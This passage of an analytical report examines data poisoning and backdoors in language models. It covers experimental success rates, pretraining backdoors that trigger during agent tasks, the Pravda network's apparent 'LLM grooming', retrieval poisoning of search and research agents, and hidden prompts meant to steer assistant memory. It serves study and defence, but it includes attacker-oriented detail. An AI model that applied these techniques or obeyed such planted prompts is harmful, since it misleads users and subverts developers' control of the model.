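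Changing the seed had less effect than changing the word or the task. Sun and colleagues repeated the poem test with three seeds on three models, and the standard deviation stayed below 7 percentage points when they averaged over the four kinds of word. Some individual results varied more. For one model and a fixed name, the rate was 63.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The seeds determined which examples went into the data, so these differences seem to depend more on the choice of poisons than on chance in the victim's training. An attacker would usually gain more from planting an easier kind of word than from trying another seed.

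The victim's training method mattered even more. In a test on three models, the average success rate was 43.1 per cent when the victim trained only a small set of added weights and 4.7 per cent when the victim trained all the weights. Sun and colleagues think that full training spreads the poison's influence over too many weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, which might explain the result instead. *Localize-and-Detect* found that halving the learning rate could stop every attack.

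### Poisoned reasoning, correct answers

The definition of success can change the reported rate as much as any of these choices. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples, some of them poisoned. In the poisoned examples, they left the question and final answer unchanged, but partway through the reasoning they put a statement that the problem was equivalent to a different one, followed by a solution to that other problem.

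One set of examples taught the model to jump from factorials to products of Fibonacci numbers, another from Fibonacci products to products of Lucas numbers, and a third from Lucas products to products of Mersenne numbers. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would make single jumps, link several of them, and end by answering the wrong problem.

| What counts as success | Success rate |
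|---|---|
| The reasoning ends on a different problem | 10.25–63.75% |
| The same, without the last of the four question types | 13.67–85% |
| The reasoning makes two jumps in a row | 0–6% |
| The reasoning makes three jumps in a row | 0–3% |
| The final answer is about a different problem | 3.25–19.25% |

Poisons made up 5.7 to 17.4 per cent of the training data in these tests, far more than in most other work on language models. The attack had no effect at the smallest budget the researchers tried, ten examples per set. The published ranges omit this result, so even the success rates under the loosest definition could start at zero.

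The same model can look very vulnerable or fairly safe depending on how attack success is defined. In one of the most heavily poisoned models, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem 63.75 per cent of the time, but the final answer did so only 14 per cent of the time. The highest final-answer rate, 19.25 per cent, came from a variant in which the researchers put a special marker before the clean answers in the poisoned examples to strengthen the attack.

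Foerster and colleagues give two reasons why the poison so rarely affected the answer. In rare cases (17 of 680 for one heavily poisoned model), the model noticed that the problems were not equivalent and reasoned its way back to the right one. More often, it reasoned about the wrong problem and then answered the right one as if the reasoning had not happened.

The researchers see this as an emerging form of robustness, but the poisoned examples may have taught it to the model. Every one of them paired bad reasoning with an unpoisoned answer, so the model could learn to ignore the reasoning. When the researchers also poisoned the final answers for the last jump, 84 per cent of the model's answers to questions of that type were about the wrong problem. The low rates show that it is hard to corrupt an answer through the reasoning alone, but not that reasoning models resist poisoning in general.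 The strict figures are relevant to an attacker who wants wrong answers, and the loose ones to an attacker who wants to mislead people who read the reasoning.

### A small share of very many answers

Most of these rates describe the outputs of an already poisoned model, so even at a low rate the model can cause harm repeatedly without another poisoning attempt.

Suppose poisoning makes a chatbot recommend the attacker's printer instead of another in one of every 1,000 answers about printers. If users ask it 200,000 questions about printers every month, the attacker gets 200 extra recommendations a month until the developer replaces the model. The smuggler, by contrast, would benefit only from an error about their own luggage.

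A low rate also makes the attack harder to find. A tester who asked this chatbot 300 questions about printers would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no poisoned answers. The tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would first have to suspect printers. Even then, a single odd recommendation would look like an ordinary mistake.

Clean models also make mistakes. If a clean chatbot gives bad advice on printers 2 per cent of the time, poisoning that adds one mistake per 1,000 answers would raise the rate to about 2.1 per cent, and most users would be hardly worse off. The attacker still benefits, because the extra mistakes all favour the same company. The same increase would matter much more in areas where a single bad answer can do serious damage, such as medicine or computer security.

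Wide use of a model can also expose the attacker. In *PoisonForge*, the planted word turned up in 0.47 per cent of outputs on unrelated tasks. At that rate, a million such outputs would include about 4,700 with an out-of-place year or name, and some users would probably notice and complain. With a backdoor, the number of users matters much less, because users see the bad behaviour only if they encounter the trigger.

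Bad answers from a poisoned model are unlikely to be spread evenly across prompts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to make a model misbehave when it carries out tasks as an agent. Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then applied three stages of post-training. In the finished model, the backdoor worked in 3.96 per cent of single tries, and it worked at least once in 32 tries on 20.0 per cent of the prompts.

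The backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on far fewer prompts than the roughly 73 per cent expected if every prompt had the same 3.96 per cent chance per try. A minority of prompts must therefore account for most of the successes. As with repeated attempts on one image, trying the same prompt again helps the attacker less than it would if all prompts were equally vulnerable. An attacker who knew which prompts worked would do far better than the average.

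### Harmful actions and closed training pipelines

Attacks that make a model produce gibberish remain the best tested, and critics doubt that the results apply to more useful attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result by Souly and colleagues makes poisoning more plausible, but points out that they did not test data theft or access to a system's memory, and that their largest model was much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

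In the agent experiments, with 2,500 poisoned documents (about 500,000 tokens), the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Souly and colleagues had made every model they tested write gibberish with a similar amount of poisoned text. Using 50,000 documents did not help, as the rate was 0.8 per cent. Without the trigger, the model never misbehaved on the same tasks, so the effect was probably real, but it was very weak. These results come from one seed and one size of model, and another design of poison might work better.

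The same experiments suggest that developers should not rely on post-training to remove a backdoor. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor worked within 32 tries on 0.2 per cent of prompts after pretraining. That rose to 22.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and was still 20.0 per cent after two further stages of training, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed almost all of the problem. Perhaps the model could not carry out tasks well enough for the backdoor to work until fine-tuning taught it how.

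Harmful behaviour seems much easier to plant during fine-tuning than during pretraining. Souly and colleagues got both Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests after a trigger, although GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples. The objection that harmful behaviour is hard to instil therefore applies most to attackers who can reach only the pretraining data. However, developers check small fine-tuning sets far more carefully, as He and colleagues argue in their position paper.

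Nobody outside the companies knows how well these attacks would work against the pretraining of a leading commercial model. The tests on GPT-3.5-turbo used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but the researchers supplied all the data, so their poisons never had to pass through the company's data collection and filtering. Souly and colleagues pretrained models on at most 260 billion tokens, whereas large models are typically trained on trillions. The trend they found is clear across a twentyfold range of training data, but it would have to continue well beyond that range to apply to the largest models.

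*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13 per cent of an outsider's attempted insertions into web pages would reach a finished training corpus. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would therefore need roughly 190,000 attempted insertions. The researchers believe that a determined attacker could manage this, but the operation would be much larger than the figure of 250 documents suggests and would give a watchful defender many more chances to notice.

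If each of the 190,000 insertions had an independent chance of entering the corpus, nearly every such campaign would place between 220 and 280 documents there. But insertions from one campaign resemble one another, so a filter that removes one may well remove them all. The estimate is for public collections of web text, and closed developers may filter more or less strictly. An attacker who doesn't know the filters can't tell whether 190,000 insertions would yield 250 poisoned documents or none.

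## What attackers have done outside the laboratory

There is no well-known, confirmed case of an outsider making a deployed model give a chosen answer to a chosen, unmodified input by poisoning its training data. It is also unclear how often people try. Vectra AI, a security company, notes in its guide *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives a figure. The company still calls the threat "no longer theoretical", but the guide's first two examples are malware in a popular model repository, which isn't data poisoning, and a laboratory study.

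### Pranksters, spammers, activists and artists

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Within a day users had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. The users didn't need to craft poisons and could see the result of every attempt immediately, but they had no particular target. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated what a user typed, which involves no learning.

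Spammers have come closer to targeted poisoning. Google's Elie Bursztein reported in 2018 that they had made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by marking spam as legitimate. These attackers controlled the labels, so they didn't need the clean-label methods that most researchers study. They could also check their progress by sending mail to their own accounts. The count includes only attempts that Google noticed.

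Some activists instead want to make future models less useful. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement, active in August 2026, that wants to do this by feeding them misleading material. This is availability poisoning, so even complete success would reveal little about how hard it is to change one chosen answer. But the movement suggests that some people will place bad data without expecting any profit, and they are hard to deter by making attempts more difficult or expensive.

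Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, is the closest in technique to the attacks in the literature. Artists use it to alter their pictures before publishing them, so that an image generator trained on enough altered pictures of cows might draw handbags when a user asks for a cow. The artists choose what the generator wrongly draws, and people see little change in the pictures. But Nightshade targets a whole concept rather than one input, and its main purpose is to discourage developers from training on art without permission. It is not publicly known whether Nightshade has affected any commercial generator.

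### 33 per cent or 5 per cent

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Several research groups therefore suspect that the articles are aimed at language models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming", but how well it works is disputed.

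Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a figure of 5 per cent from tests of four chatbots in April 2025, a few weeks after the NewsGuard report. The full NewsGuard report, which the AI Incident Database has republished, gives enough detail to compare the two results.

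| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material tested | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 questions |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim was true, one third trying to elicit misinformation | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
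| Responses that repeated a claim | 151 (33.55%) | 21 (5%) |
| Responses that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. One NewsGuard question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and required a yes or no. If NewsGuard's neutral prompts had also produced false claims 5 per cent of the time, its other prompts, which assumed a falsehood or asked for one, would have needed a rate of about 48 per cent to reach the published total. That rate is quite possible for such prompts.

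Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers in which a chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The published scoring rules don't fully support this, because they class such answers as debunks. But they do count an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with a mild caveat, which is a looser standard than requiring the chatbot to confirm the claim.

Timing may also have mattered. Some of the stories were only weeks old when NewsGuard tested them, and by late April a chatbot that searched the web could have found more rebuttals, including NewsGuard's own. The failure rate on Pravda claims, counting both false answers and non-responses, fell from 52 per cent in the March audit to 24 per cent in NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The two audits may have tested different claims, so the drop is only suggestive.

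The two studies nearly agree on how often chatbots link to Pravda sites. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR, which found the network among the sources for two of 30 queries, or 7 per cent. All three tests suggest that chatbots sometimes find and cite the network. They differ much more on how often a chatbot then presents what it finds as true.

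### Gaps in the news as easy targets

The averages combine very different results for different chatbots and questions. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, while Grok did so six times and Copilot 28 times. All 34 links came in answers to the ten narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none came in answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Copilot therefore linked to the network in 35 per cent of its answers to narrow questions (28 of 80).

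Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot searching for such a topic may find only the propaganda. They conclude that the problem is mostly a shortage of good information, not manipulation, and that ordinary users will rarely encounter it because few people ask such specific questions.

The second point is persuasive, but the first sets up an unnecessary choice. An attacker who can choose the topic would pick one that others have written little about, just as an attacker on an image classifier would pick an easy target. A data void explains why planting text works, but not whether someone planted the text for that purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but think this one doesn't, because Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin stories indiscriminately. Lawfare attributes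 some failures to accident and others to deliberate grooming.

Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support, and Gemini, which never linked to the network, gave 14 of the 21. Most of the false answers behind the 5 per cent figure therefore have no visible connection to Pravda. They could come from other websites, training data or hallucination.

Data voids can't explain every case of state propaganda in chatbot answers. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of English ones and 4.0 per cent of Latvian ones. These citations were most common on well-documented topics. Only 1 per cent of them were to the Pravda network, and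 most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations did not become more common before the election, so the researchers attribute them to how the assistants select sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The answers were also generally factual, so a citation to one of these sources doesn't show that the assistant repeated a falsehood.

Even a low rate could matter with enough users. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The estimate multiplies several rough quantities, so an error in any of them changes the total. One is the popularity of Ukraine as a Google search topic, which is used as a proxy for what people ask chatbots. The estimate also doesn't measure how many answers are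 false, since a "Russian-influenced" answer can be accurate.

### Training data or live search

None of these audits shows that Pravda has poisoned a model's training data. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning what they find by searching when a user asks a question. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), changed this to training data. NewsGuard's full report encourages the confusion by discussing both. The chatbots more likely found the articles they cited through live search. In an audit NewsGuard published on 6 March 2025, some chatbots linked to stories from February, which left hardly any time to train and release a new model.

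The best evidence on training data comes from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, whose *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items, so even if one crawl held all 40,000 articles, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it. That is a fiftieth of the share that Zhang and colleagues poisoned to make models favour a product or a false fact.

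DFRLab tested whether such text reaches a finished model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The test could not show whether Pravda's articles had also reached the model, because the network published most of them after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

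Other campaigns failed the test. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, reached the archive empty because they load their text with a script that the crawler doesn't run. These cases illustrate how much an attack can depend on the first factor in $p_{\text{field}}$, the chance that poisons enter the data and survive cleaning. Glassbridge's web design apparently reduced that chance to almost zero.

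DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT article supports this if propaganda in the broad sense counts as compromise. But RT wrote that article for human readers, and a model that can reproduce a text may still give answers that contradict its claims. Showing that targeted poisoning succeeded would require comparing the model's answers with those of a similar model trained without the planted text.

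### Easier ways to change an answer

Anyone who wants to change what a chatbot says about a product or a war can plant text where its search can find it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 90 per cent success rate with five planted texts per question in a database of millions. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run, and can often ask the question, read the answer, revise the text and try again. A search index that updates daily allows far more attempts than a model retrained every quarter.

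The same approach works on AI agents that do research. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. They asked three commercial agents to investigate each topic, without mentioning any dataset. The agents retrieved the altered data in 84 per cent of 450 runs. The final write-up contained the false finding with no caveat in 49.56 per cent, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 per cent. The attack's success rate ranged from 31 per cent for OpenAI's Codex to 62 per cent for Google's Gemini CLI.

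These were controlled experiments in private repositories, and the researchers say nobody has yet observed the attack in practice. They also found that the success rate fell to zero when agents had to check where a dataset came from and whether its numbers looked plausible. That test had 150 runs, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2 per cent. Attackers who knew about the checks could also try to prepare for them.

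Some companies already try to influence AI assistants by a shortcut that doesn't involve training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft researchers looked through 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to influence the memory of AI assistants, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. A company hides the prompt behind a button that offers an AI summary of a page, and the prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These companies have much the same motive as the retailer who wants to harm a competitor, but their method takes effect at once. Its effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

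Propagandists may be doing the same. The British think tank Demos tested five models on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, 16.6 per cent of the answers used the material in ways that could help spread it, while 52 per cent rejected or refuted the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that Demos analysed 3,000 answers and warned of "RAG poisoning", which means placing false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find. OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

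An attacker can also fine-tune a model and publish it, which removes the need to reach someone else's training set. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a July 2026 demonstration by the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear. With ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, she got a model to write code that would let attackers run commands on the user's machine. An attacker would still have to persuade people to download the model.

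These alternatives make training-time poisoning less attractive to anyone whose target is a chatbot that searches the web. They don't help the smuggler, because a luggage scanner doesn't look anything up before it classifies a bag. They also don't help an attacker who wants a lasting effect. DFRLab points out that a developer can quickly block a website from search results, but removing its influence from a trained model may require expensive retraining.

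The two kinds of attack also overlap, because a web page that a chatbot finds today may be in the training data of next year's model. An article published by the Pravda operators could influence chatbots through both live search and training data. Easy retrieval attacks could therefore increase the amount of poisoned training data even if nobody sets out to poison it.

### Precautions without a count of attacks

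Organisations worried about poisoning before there was much evidence of it. The 2020 survey of 28 organisations measured how much respondents feared poisoning, not how many had suffered an attack. It also came before chatbots were widely used, so it is a poor guide to what practitioners think now.

In a 2025 information sheet, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners advise organisations to verify where their data come from and to run quality checks, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for secure and resilient systems in national security and other safety-critical uses. To explain the danger, ExecutiveGov cites the experiments with 250 documents, demonstrations in which researchers hid instructions in files that a chatbot read, and the Pravda network. None of these is a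 confirmed case of a targeted attack through training data.

The advice to check the origin of data may still be worthwhile even if deliberate poisoning is rare, because such checks also catch accidental errors, copyright problems and rubbish. A very computationally demanding defence, such as running hundreds of models and taking a vote, is hard to justify without a better estimate of the threat.

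At least one developer has acted on the Pravda reports. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, reports removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data and applying extra filters to Russian-language text. The developer believes nobody had filtered state propaganda this way before. If so, other models may have trained on it, although companies that keep their methods secret could be doing something similar. A blocklist also needs constant updating, because the network keeps adding sites and its stories appear elsewhere too.

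### How much the lack of known cases proves

The scarcity of confirmed attacks is reassuring only if successful attacks usually come to light. If each success has a chance $r$ of becoming public, the chance that $n$ independent successes have all stayed hidden is $(1-r)^n$. When $r$ is 50 per cent, there is only a 3 per cent chance that five successes would all stay hidden. When $r$ is 1 per cent, there is still a 5 per cent chance that 298 would. At that rate, an empty record is compatible with anything from zero to a few hundred successful attacks.

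For an attack on a single target, $r$ could well be that low. If the luggage scanner passes the smuggler's bag, the error looks like any of the scanner's other occasional mistakes, so the operator has little reason to search the training data for a cause. Even someone who suspected poisoning would need the exact dataset and would have to retrain the model without the suspicious images to see whether the error went away. A company that did all this might prefer not to publish the result.

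Campaigns that depend on volume are much easier to spot. The Pravda network's websites were public, so French investigators were able to identify it in February 2024, a year before NewsGuard measured its effect on chatbots. Outsiders can search Common Crawl for planted text, as DFRLab did, but they can't search a company's private data. An attack that spoiled thousands of answers a month would also give many users a chance to complain. The record is therefore better evidence against large, successful campaigns on widely used models than against a few altered images aimed at one bag.

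The lack of known cases doesn't support the opposite view either. Attackers may be succeeding undetected, failing, or not trying because bribery, hidden prompts and planted web pages are easier. The public record would look much the same whichever is true. Audits of training sets could help distinguish these possibilities, because poisoned data may remain in a dataset even when the attack has failed.
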